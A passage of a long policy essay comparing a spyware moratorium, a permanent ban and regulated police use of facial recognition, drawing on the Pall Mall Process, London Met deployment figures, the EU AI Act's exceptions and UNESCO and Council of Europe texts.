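In spring 2022 Catalina Devandas, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, became the first state representative to call publicly for a moratorium on spyware, according to *Stop Pegasus*, by the digital rights group Access Now. She was speaking at an event the group hosted. She called for an immediate halt to the "use" of spyware, whereas the UN experts had called for a halt to its sale and transfer. Access Now welcomed her call but added that a comprehensive moratorium would have to cover use, sale and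 transfer. None of the main exporting states followed Costa Rica.

Other governments chose narrower measures. The European Union revised its export regulation in 2021, after a long dispute in which at least nine member states argued for weaker human rights protections. Exporters now need a licence even for unlisted surveillance tools if their authorities tell them the buyer may use the tools for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Unlike a moratorium, the regulation lets sales continue unless an authority intervenes.

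The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, which restricted American companies from supplying it. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that threatens US national security or foreign policy interests, as officials explained in the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Executive Order on Commercial Spyware* (2023). The focus on US interests is understandable, since spyware customers have also spied on officials. Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, counts US diplomats and members of the European Parliament among the victims.

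Three days later, the United States and ten other governments, including Costa Rica's, issued the *Joint Statement on Efforts To Counter the Proliferation and Misuse* (2023), published by the White House. They promised safeguards for their own use of spyware and agreed to prevent exports to buyers likely to use it for malicious cyber activity, in line with their existing laws. The September 2024 version, *Joint Statement on Efforts to Counter the Proliferation & Misuse* (2024), lists 21 governments. Latvia decided to join that November, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia and other countries to tackle proliferation and misuse of commercial spyware* (2024).

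Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024. It brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a diplomatic term that covers spyware and other hacking tools for sale. In April 2025, 45 states and international organisations attended a conference in Paris, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The conference produced a code of practice for states, which 21 governments backed at first and 27 back now.

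The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary and non-binding. States that support it undertake to consider the risk of repression when they license exports, to limit each licence to a specific end user and a lawful purpose, and to have a court or another independent body review their own use. Many of the other promises are weaker. Of the 47 practices, 17 begin with "exploring", including the one on excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts. Of the 27 supporters, 23 are European. Israel and Costa Rica are not supporters.

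On 11 November 2026 the process added guidelines for companies. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 43 countries attended the conference and 14 governments, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed the text. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk, but there are no penalties for those that don't.

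### A voluntary code or a halt

The guidelines are close to Kaye's wording on sales and support, but they reverse the burden of proof. His moratorium would block every sale until the vendor had shown that its safeguards worked, whereas the guidelines let a sale go ahead unless the vendor itself identifies a credible risk. A vendor that assesses risk strictly therefore loses the contract.

An earlier case offered some evidence of how the spyware industry treats voluntary standards. In 2013 a British government body accepted a complaint that Gamma had supplied spyware to Bahrain in breach of guidelines for multinational companies. The body later made several recommendations, but Kaye found no evidence that Gamma had carried them out or even acknowledged them.

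Bahraini dissidents have since made more progress in court. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain can't claim sovereign immunity against two men who accuse it of infecting their computers with FinFisher in London in 2011, according to Computer Weekly's *Bahrain cannot claim sovereign immunity for spyware attack against UK dissidents* (2026). The ruling lets the men pursue their claim, as Kaye wanted victims to be able to do, but doesn't decide whether Bahrain was responsible.

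Civil society groups interviewed for Starks (2026), *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, were lukewarm about the new guidelines. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said the groups had pushed for mandatory kill switches, which Kaye had asked for in 2019. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, saw good momentum but noted that governments have no clear way to track or report what each of them does. Without one, it will be hard to tell whether the code changes anything.

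The process has also struggled to include companies that sell the kinds of intrusion services that contribute to repression abroad. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in 2025 that industry participants such as NCC Group and Thales don't market such services. Some participants complained that Britain and France were restricting other countries' access while championing their own spyware industries.

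One advantage of the code is that it applies to governments, which are the industry's customers. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues for starting with them. If 27 governments refused to buy from any vendor that also supplied abusive governments, vendors would have to choose between markets. The code also preserves uses that governments won't readily give up, such as investigating organised crime, which a halt on use would suspend.

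It is fairer to compare the code with what its existing supporters could do together than with a halt that every country obeys, since no such halt is on offer. Those supporters include several exporting states, and nothing in the code stops them from refusing licences wherever surveillance fails Kaye's second test, authorisation by an independent court. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre asked for something similar in November: clear limits on use, binding conditions on public purchasing and enforceable law. Refusing licences together would be a partial moratorium, which seems a more promising demand than a universal one. The code is much weaker than a halt because a government can support it without refusing any sales.

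### How far the case carries over to AI surveillance

Kaye included facial recognition among the technologies he surveyed. His main example was China's use of it to pick out Uighurs by their appearance and record their movements. Much of the technology appeared to come from Chinese companies, both state-owned and private, so an export ban by other countries would have changed little.

Advanced spyware is hard to make, and recognition software isn't. Developers can download working face-matching code for free, and many companies sell finished products that run on ordinary cameras. A handful of exporting states therefore can't control the supply. Cutting off servicing would also do less. Faces don't get security updates, so the imagined city's software would go on matching them long after its supplier withdrew. (Platforms that combine camera, phone and payment records probably depend more on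 their vendors, so a halt on servicing might work better there.)

The licence rule would also be difficult to write. The Wassenaar states could define intrusion software partly by its design, because it evades detection or defeats a device's protections. Face matching has no comparable feature. Much the same software can sort holiday photographs or search a crowd for dissidents, depending on the database and who is using it.

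Breaches would be harder to discover, too. Citizen Lab and Amnesty could expose Pegasus because it left traces on phones that victims handed over for examination. Someone who walks past a camera has no such evidence to hand over. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) devotes its first chapter to facial recognition, including its use at protests, but researchers who investigate such use need contracts, leaks or court records.

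Kaye's conditions on use fit face recognition much better than his conditions on sale do. The imagined city could publish its plans and consult residents before buying any software, as Oakland does. A judge could approve a search of stored footage for one murder suspect, although the software would still have to process other people's faces to find him. Live matching fits less well, because the cameras scan 100,000 people a day and a judge can't have authorised surveillance of each of them. The city could never use live matching if it had to meet Kaye's standard for everyone whose face it scanned, rather than just for the ten people on its watchlist.

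## The case for a permanent ban on biometric mass surveillance

Supporters of a permanent ban agree that live matching can't meet Kaye's standard for everyone in a crowd, and they think this should settle the question. They think a moratorium concedes too much, because a city could meet all of OHCHR's conditions for ending the pause and still leave nobody anonymous in public. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) makes the general argument that better design or oversight can reduce some harms, but that others are inherent in a system's purpose and no safeguard is enough for those.

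### Three calls for a ban

In June 2021, three months before OHCHR called for a moratorium, Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations drafted the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). More than 200 organisations and individuals signed it, according to Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. Amnesty International (2021) said the drafters wanted to help groups move from supporting a moratorium to a ban.

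The signatories accepted that a moratorium would allow time for research and public debate, but said it was already clear that both would only confirm the case for a ban. This is a weak prediction, since nobody knows the results of studies that haven't been done. The argument makes more sense if the signatories object to identifying people in public at all, because then no study of accuracy could change their conclusion.

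The signatories' ban would cover governments and companies, both in public places and in places people can't avoid, such as workplaces and housing developments. States would stop buying tools for mass surveillance and exclude the results from criminal trials. The signatories also wanted companies to stop making and selling these tools, which OHCHR didn't ask companies to do that September.

Two EU bodies made a similar demand eleven days after the letter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They were responding to the European Commission's draft AI Act, which would have barred police from using live biometric identification in public, with a list of exceptions. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they asked for a general ban on AI that recognises faces, gait,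 voices or other human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context".

In the press release *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the heads of the two EU data protection bodies argued that live facial recognition "may" call the essence of fundamental rights into question. If it does, no benefit can justify using it. That "may", and their description of a ban as the "necessary starting point", leave more room for reconsidering the ban than the letter's "now and forever". Regulators who apply privacy law are harder to dismiss than campaigners, but their opinion was only advisory, and EU legislators kept exceptions for the police.

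In 2025, the chair of the UN working group on business and human rights, Lyra Jakulevičienė, asked states to set red lines on AI systems that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. Her examples were remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. The working group, which had backed a moratorium on spyware sales in 2021, was presenting a report on how states and companies buy and use AI. The report criticised existing laws for containing broad exceptions.

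The three texts differ in scope. The table applies their wording to five uses of face recognition.

| Use | Ban letter | Joint opinion | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police scan a crowd live against a watchlist | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Police search stored footage to see who joined a march | Banned | Banned | Unclear: it names only real-time recognition, but "mass surveillance" may cover this |
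| A shop scans every customer for suspected thieves | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |
| Police compare one picture of a robber with their arrest photographs | Unclear | Unclear | Not on its list |
| A passenger unlocks her phone on a train | Allowed | Banned, if read literally | Allowed |

The EU bodies almost certainly did not mean to ban biometric phone locks, but they did mean to cover stored footage. They argued that a delay protects people very little when a system can identify thousands of them within a few hours, and that identifying protesters afterwards is also likely to deter them. If they are right, banning only real-time recognition leaves a large gap, because a city could switch off live matching and run the same search the next morning.

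### What better accuracy can't fix

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the city's watchlist now holds 20 people, and all of them pass the cameras on a day when the software scans 100,000 faces. The software still catches 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so police receive 18 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones.

The supplier then improves the software until it wrongly flags only 0.001% of other passers-by. Police still receive 18 correct alerts but now only about one wrong one, so most people would probably say that the city has met OHCHR's condition on accuracy. The software still searches all 100,000 faces, which is more than 5,500 for every correct alert, the same number as before.

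For supporters of a ban, the improvement may even make things worse. A hundred false alerts a day waste a lot of police time, which gives a police chief a practical reason to limit the system. That reason disappears when there is only one. The 2021 letter warned that greater accuracy would "only perfect" these systems "as instruments of surveillance". The numbers would also be the same if the 20 people on the list were the organisers of a lawful strike, and the harm would then come from the 18 correct alerts.

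A ban would also avoid the problem of choosing who certifies that a moratorium's conditions have been met. If the matching is illegal at any error rate, nobody has to decide how many errors are "significant".

A defender of the software could reply that almost nothing happens to the other 99,980 people. The software measures a face, finds no match and deletes the measurements within a second, without any officer seeing them. That is much less intrusive than a search of someone's pockets. The letter's signatories anticipated part of this reply. They said it makes no difference if a system processes faces only inside the camera or never links them to names, because it can still single people out. They added that even the possibility that such a system is running discourages people from exercising their rights. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people behave differently when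 they know they might be identified.

### The evidence that surveillance deters people

The surveys that OHCHR cited in 2022 covered communications. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues came closer to the subject of political protest. They interviewed 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees included opposition party members, journalists and human rights defenders.

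Respondents overwhelmingly said that, because of surveillance, they censored themselves, people avoided anyone they believed the state was watching, and groups lost the trust they needed to organise. One activist in Zimbabwe had given up on big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends instead.

This is the harm that ban supporters have in mind, but the study can't show how common it is, because the researchers deliberately chose people with experience of surveillance and had no comparison group. In Zimbabwe, critics of the government also risk torture and forced disappearance, and many interviewees worried about informers rather than cameras. The researchers think similar effects are likely elsewhere, because people are reacting to fear of what may follow, not to a particular technology. They cite interviews about anti-fracking protests in Britain, in which one person said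 local sympathisers were too scared to get involved because the police were filming.

A larger study, *Pushed into the Shadows*, followed in 2026. Special rapporteur Gina Romero worked on it with Fussey and Murray, and it draws on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states who had all been targets of digital surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that some people stayed away from assemblies, avoided certain contacts or stopped using social media, in democracies as well as under authoritarian governments. Others carried on but used encrypted messaging or softened their language.

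The study had fewer than two participants per state on average. It shows that similar reactions occur in very different countries, but not what share of people react this way. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier study, because two researchers worked on both.

Research on internet use after Edward Snowden's disclosures does not rely on self-reports. Murray and colleagues cite Marthews and Tucker, who examined how people's online searches changed after they learned more about state surveillance. Such studies suggest that people search less for information that might seem suspicious. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but reading at home is very different from marching past a camera.

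Together, the research makes it hard to deny that surveillance deters some lawful political activity. It doesn't isolate the effect of face recognition, and Murray and colleagues consider it untenable to do so for any single technique, because states use several at once. The 2026 study found that the people under surveillance also experience these techniques as parts of one system.

That finding complicates the case for banning a single technology. If people fear the system as a whole, they may stay at home even after the city stops matching faces, because it can still track their phones. The effects can also occur when people merely believe that someone is watching, so people would have to believe that the ban was being enforced. Comparing protest turnout in similar cities, before and after one of them banned face matching, would test the effect of a ban more directly.

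The difficulty of measuring deterrence also gives ban supporters an argument. Romero (2026), in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, complains that people have long dismissed these effects as too subjective or too hard to prove. Murray and colleagues write that security agencies in court can point to successful operations, while the harm to society gets little scrutiny and less weight. Police can show a judge a list of arrests, for example, but no one has a list of the people who stayed away from a march. If judges and officials consistently undercount this harm, a fixed rule may produce better results than weighing each deployment separately. This is probably the best argument for a ban over case-by-case review, although it doesn't establish how large the uncounted harm is.

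### Face recognition at protests

Ban supporters rely mainly on documented cases for evidence about face recognition itself. Privacy International's October 2026 report collects examples of governments using it to identify, monitor and track protesters, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret, with case studies from Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. Some governments also ban face coverings at protests to make such surveillance easier, according to the organisation's summary in EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*. In *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (2026), Romero also warns that laws against face coverings are eroding anonymity. These laws matter a great deal because a mask is almost the only protection protesters can arrange for themselves.

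According to the civil society alliance CIVICUS, Russian authorities use face recognition to stop past protesters from joining new protests. This depends on the software recognising the right people.

British police planned to use live facial recognition at protests on 16 May 2026. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that this would put many people off expressing their views, and objected that Parliament had never explicitly authorised the technology (Big Brother Watch, 2026). Big Brother Watch signed the 2021 letter, but his second objection supports a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, since Parliament could answer it by passing a law.

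Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* finds that some technologies are "disproportionately intrusive by design" and that nobody should use them. The collected cases can't establish this on their own. They show that democracies as well as autocracies use face recognition on protesters, but not how often, or how many people stayed away from protests as a result. They would also support a narrower rule against using face recognition at protests, which is roughly what OHCHR asked for in 2020.

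To extend this argument to a full ban, supporters must also claim that other uses will spread to protests. The letter argued that the mere existence of these tools creates incentives for "function creep", the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the original one. This is plausible in the imagined city, where the cameras on the shopping street also cover the route of the march and police would only have to leave the software running during it.

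### Missing children and serious crime

A ban would prevent police from using live matching even when it might save a life. The Commission's 2021 draft made exceptions for such cases, including finding missing children, preventing imminent terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

The letter says that police already have enough staff and technology to keep people safe. It calls the security benefits of biometric mass surveillance questionable and says that the violation of rights would "always" vastly outweigh them. "Always" is too strong, because scanning the passengers at one railway station for an hour might find an abducted child with little loss of privacy, and the letter offers no evidence to the contrary.

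The EU data protection bodies had a better reply. They pointed out that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify using the system continuously. If the city catches its 20 wanted people this week, it will have other names next week, so an exception for serious crime could soon mean scanning everyone every day. The argument is weaker for missing children, because a city rarely has to search for one who is in immediate danger.

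Ban supporters can argue that even an exception for finding missing children requires building the whole surveillance system. To look for a child within the hour, a city must already have connected its cameras, installed the software and trained its staff. Once the system is in place, only the law and the good faith of officials prevent other uses.

Live biometric matching is partly comparable to phone tapping. Telephone companies can intercept any line, and many countries rely on judges to keep the practice within limits. But a tap covers one suspect's line, while live matching covers everyone in view. A judge could still limit the search to one place and a few hours, as OHCHR suggested in 2022 for surveillance of public spaces generally.

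Public opinion seems closer to regulated use than to a ban. *Face Recognition* (2024), a proposed framework for judging when use is proportionate, cites a survey of 4,109 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and another of 2,291 people by Monash University in Australia. Respondents had fears about the technology but were open to police use if it had a demonstrable public benefit and rules protected their biometric data. These results make a ban harder to win politically, but they don't necessarily weaken the moral case for it. Rights exist partly to protect minorities, and most people reached by a general survey have little reason to expect to be put on a watchlist.

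### Where mass surveillance begins

Global Partners Digital says that governments, technologists, civil society groups and faith leaders broadly agree on a red line against biometric mass surveillance. They may agree less on what the term covers. Police who scan a crowd for one murder suspect are using an untargeted method for a targeted aim. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Romero's April 2026 report recommends prohibiting face recognition "used indiscriminately". Police could argue that scanning for 20 named suspects is not indiscriminate.

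The joint opinion provides a basis for a clearer rule. In it, the EU bodies insisted that police owe legal duties to everyone they monitor in an open area, not only suspects. By that reasoning, the test is whose faces the software examines, not whom the police hope to find. Live matching would then count as mass surveillance even if the watchlist held one name, and so would searching stored footage of a march. Comparing a single picture of a robber with arrest photographs would not, because the software examines only one face from the street. The letter's signatories might not accept that exemption, since they also worried about one-to-many matching in criminal investigations.

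Even this rule is hard to apply when the police use a larger database. If they compare the robber's picture with every driving licence photograph in the country, the software examines only one face from the street but searches the photographs of millions of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. The signatories considered such databases a threat in themselves, because people usually haven't freely chosen to be in them. A law based on their demand would therefore need to specify both where the police may point cameras and which photographs they may search.

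## The case for permitted use under rules: what governments have adopted

A law can specify where police may point cameras, and whose photographs they may search, without banning face recognition. The European Union has adopted such a law and Britain plans one. Supporters accept that the technology is intrusive. They argue that it helps police catch dangerous people they would otherwise miss, and that warrants, audits and limits on watchlists can keep the harm to everyone else low.

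### What police say they gain

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live matching more openly than most forces and publishes its results. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition* lists its aims as finding wanted criminals, safeguarding vulnerable people and protecting the public from harm. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, warning that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals. His warning supports adopting new tools in general, but to pass the necessity test the police must also show that nothing less intrusive would work as well.

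The Metropolitan Police's main argument on that point is that the people it arrests using facial recognition might otherwise have stayed at large, and that finding them in other ways takes far more officer time. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes several cases. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the cameras identified a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Ordinary policing had not found him, although it would help to know how hard police had looked.

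Another case is less persuasive. In July 2025 cameras in Lewisham, in south-east London, alerted officers to a registered sex offender who lived there. The officers found that he was breaching a court order by using an application that hid his search history, and he went to prison. The cameras saved time, which matters to a stretched police force, but registered sex offenders have to tell the police where they live, so an officer could have visited him at home to check on him.

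Finding missing people is cited more often as a reason for live matching than as a reported result. The Met's 2025 announcement gives the number of arrests but not the number of missing people found.

### London's results

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Met scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, over a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. The software raised ten false alerts. Officers didn't stop four of the misidentified people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

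The Met has also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, where it had previously relied on vans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the number of faces scanned there, and *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives the number of arrests. British Transport Police ran a separate rail trial that cost £320,000 (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports the Met's total for the calendar year 2025, which overlaps with the force's own reporting year.

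| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Met, calendar year 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | Not given in the local count |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 1 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 |

The Met's false alert rate is about one in 300,000. The imagined city's software, at one in 1,000, was about 300 times worse. The Met's rate is also below the one in 100,000 that the city's testers would have struggled to demonstrate during a moratorium. This is awkward for supporters of a pause, because the Met collected the evidence by using the technology. (Supervised trials might have produced the same evidence, if the moratorium had allowed them.)

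The Met counted its own alerts and arrests, but the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, tested the software at the thresholds the force uses. The results above don't include the number of wanted people who walked past unrecognised. Without that number, a very low false alert rate doesn't show that the system works well, because the force may have set a high threshold.

An alert can also be correct when the person has done nothing wrong. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says that police did not want to arrest most of the people the system flagged. If she is right, the software probably raised more than 1,900 alerts in the year. Some of the people flagged were on the watchlist so that officers could check whether they were obeying court orders. At the 2025 carnival, police stopped 30 registered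 sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. A year later, according to the Home Office, they stopped 86 and arrested seven.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The Met pointed out that the sample was very small and reported that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC. Whether that is right depends on the racial makeup of the people who passed the cameras. If half of them were black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18, which is weak evidence of bias. If 30% were black, it would happen about one time in 600. The makeup of the watchlist matters too, since the software flags people who resemble someone on it. Ten cases can't settle the question, but they are a good reason to publish these figures every year.

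The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is much weaker than the evidence on arrests. The Home Office says overall crime in the Croydon pilot area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These comparisons with the previous year can't separate the cameras' effect from a wider trend. The Met had also credited face recognition with record-low murder rates across London, so at least one kind of crime was also low in places without fixed cameras.

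Police scanned similar numbers of people in Croydon and in the railway trial, but the scans led to 173 arrests in Croydon and none in the railway trial. More than 60% of those arrested in Croydon had committed their offences there, so the police had chosen a place where wanted people were likely to pass. The results support live matching in some places, and give a court or regulator a reason to ask for evidence about each new location.

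### Britain's safeguards

When the Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, it puts up signs near the cameras, immediately deletes a passer-by's biometric data if there is no match, and has an officer review each alert before anyone acts on it. Big Brother Watch and Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had wrongly identified in February 2024, challenged the force in court and lost. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear, precise and effective safeguards.

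The ruling counts against the claim that live matching always fails the legal tests, since a court applied such tests and disagreed. But it concerned the Met's policy, so a particular deployment could still be disproportionate. The Met also overstated what the public had endorsed when it announced that 85% of Londoners back live face recognition to keep them safe. According to the BBC, the survey asked about locating serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who are a risk to themselves. Those uses are narrower than routine checks on whether people are obeying court orders.

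On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a specific law on police face recognition. Forces would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, meaning only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. Ministers said in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that the watchdog would absorb and expand the roles of existing oversight bodies.

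The intelligence requirement may restrict very little, because on a street with hundreds of thousands of visitors, officers can nearly always believe that somebody on a long watchlist could be present. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Met planned to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026. The Met could probably meet the requirement there every day. The announcement doesn't propose that a judge approve each deployment.

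William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises the government on the subject, supports the plan but wants much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he says live face recognition is intrusive and conflicts directly with fundamental rights. He asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a given product works, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The answer to any of these questions could decide whether the safeguards have much effect.

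The government put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans before it announced the law, and the bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November. OHCHR wanted states to put the law in place first. According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), Scotland's government intends to follow that order by making sure that police use would be lawful before any deployment starts.

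### The EU's ban on live matching and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act is much stricter. The European Parliament had backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts, but the compromise reached that December let police keep some uses. Article 5 now forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

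- **Victims and missing people.** Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- **Threats.** They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. For terrorist attacks, a genuine and foreseeable threat is enough.
- **Suspects in serious crimes.** They may locate or identify a person suspected of an offence on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

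"Real-time" includes short delays, so a force can't escape the ban by waiting a minute before it runs the search.

A country that wants to use these exceptions has to pass its own law, which may allow all of them or only some. Without that law, its police can't use live matching, so the default is close to what supporters of a ban want. But Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU law on policing and criminal justice, so the ban on police use doesn't bind Denmark, and it binds Ireland only where Ireland has joined the EU's rules on police and judicial cooperation.

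Where national law allows it, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They also need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls this an "express and specific authorisation". The court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. Nobody may suffer a legal penalty based on a match alone.

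This comes close to Kaye's standard for spyware, but it wouldn't satisfy supporters of a complete ban, because the cameras still scan everyone else who walks past.

Much of what the Met does would probably be illegal under these rules. Harassment isn't on the list of serious crimes, so police could not have used live matching to find the man at the carnival. The sex offender in Lewisham wasn't suspected of a new crime when the cameras flagged him. Permanent cameras on a shopping street would be hard to reconcile with a strict time limit.

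The ban covers police use of the software but not its sale, so companies can still make and export it. Use by shops and stadiums falls under EU data protection law instead. The Act forbids some related practices more broadly, including harmful social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or camera footage to build databases. It also forbids using biometric data to sort people by race or religion, with an exception for some police uses. These provisions overlap with the outright bans OHCHR asked for in 2021.

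The ban on live matching has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says the amendments kept all existing bans and added two on unrelated subjects: sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the exceptions for police.

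### Searches of recordings and national security

The amendments affected searches of stored footage. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats such searches separately from live matching, classing them as high-risk rather than forbidden and setting much looser rules for them in article 26.

Police may search recordings for a suspect in any criminal offence. They need permission from a court or an administrative authority, but can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start. They don't need permission to identify a possible suspect for the first time if they rely on verifiable facts linked directly to the offence. A detective with a clear picture of someone breaking a window could therefore search for that person's name without permission. The Act prohibits untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat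 of one or a missing person.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so these limits don't apply yet. Until then, police have to follow older EU data protection rules. Crow's Nest reported in October 2026 that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. The new rules might well have allowed searches for some of them, who had presumably committed serious offences. But the case shows how much a country can do with recordings even when live matching is largely illegal.

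In March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban on live face recognition by police took effect, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify attendees. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so live matching would break the AI Act, but the ban probably doesn't apply if officers photograph the crowd and search for names the next day.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an intelligence agency or a private contractor. The exclusion does not cover systems that also serve other purposes, so police who share a camera network with an intelligence agency still have to follow the Act. But when a government classifies surveillance of a protest movement as a national security matter, the Act does not protect the protesters, who have to rely on national law and human rights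 treaties.

### What the international texts commit states to

Outside the EU, the clearest statement against mass surveillance is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all UNESCO member states adopted in November 2021 (UN News, *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* describes the text as a ban on using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

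Calling the UNESCO recommendation a ban is misleading. It says that AI "should not" serve these purposes, and states apply it voluntarily, as Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes. UNESCO planned to ask members for regular progress reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, but it can't penalise governments that ignore the recommendation. The text also doesn't define mass surveillance, so Britain can endorse it and maintain that scanning a crowd for wanted people doesn't count.

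The number of signatories is less impressive than it looks, because agreeing required nothing of them. Global Issues pointed out at the time that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. The United States and Israel, which both matter a great deal here, were not members, having left at the end of 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

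The UN Human Rights Council was more cautious in resolution 54/21, adopted in October 2023. The resolution acknowledged that some new technologies may be incompatible with human rights law. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age*, it used stronger language than before on remote biometric surveillance, raising concerns about proportionality. The resolution did not ask states to stop using such surveillance. The Council's resolution on human rights defenders includes a call against biometric mass surveillance that is much closer to UNESCO's wording, but it isn't binding either.

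The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU, the United States and Israel signed it on the first day, but it binds only those that ratify it. Its preamble opposes using AI for repression, including through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance. None of its binding articles forbids mass surveillance or face recognition.

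Article 16 of the treaty requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the closest that a binding international text comes to the UN's calls. But each government decides which uses are incompatible, and it could meet the requirement by carrying out an assessment and concluding that no moratorium or ban is needed.

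The exemptions weaken the treaty further. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects its other human rights obligations. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all, and each party has some choice in how it covers private companies.

| Text | Wording on surveillance | Binding? | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | AI "should not" serve mass surveillance | No | None stated for police or security agencies |
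| Human Rights Council resolution 54/21 (2023) | Raises concerns about the proportionality of remote biometric surveillance | No | None needed, because it forbids no specific technology |
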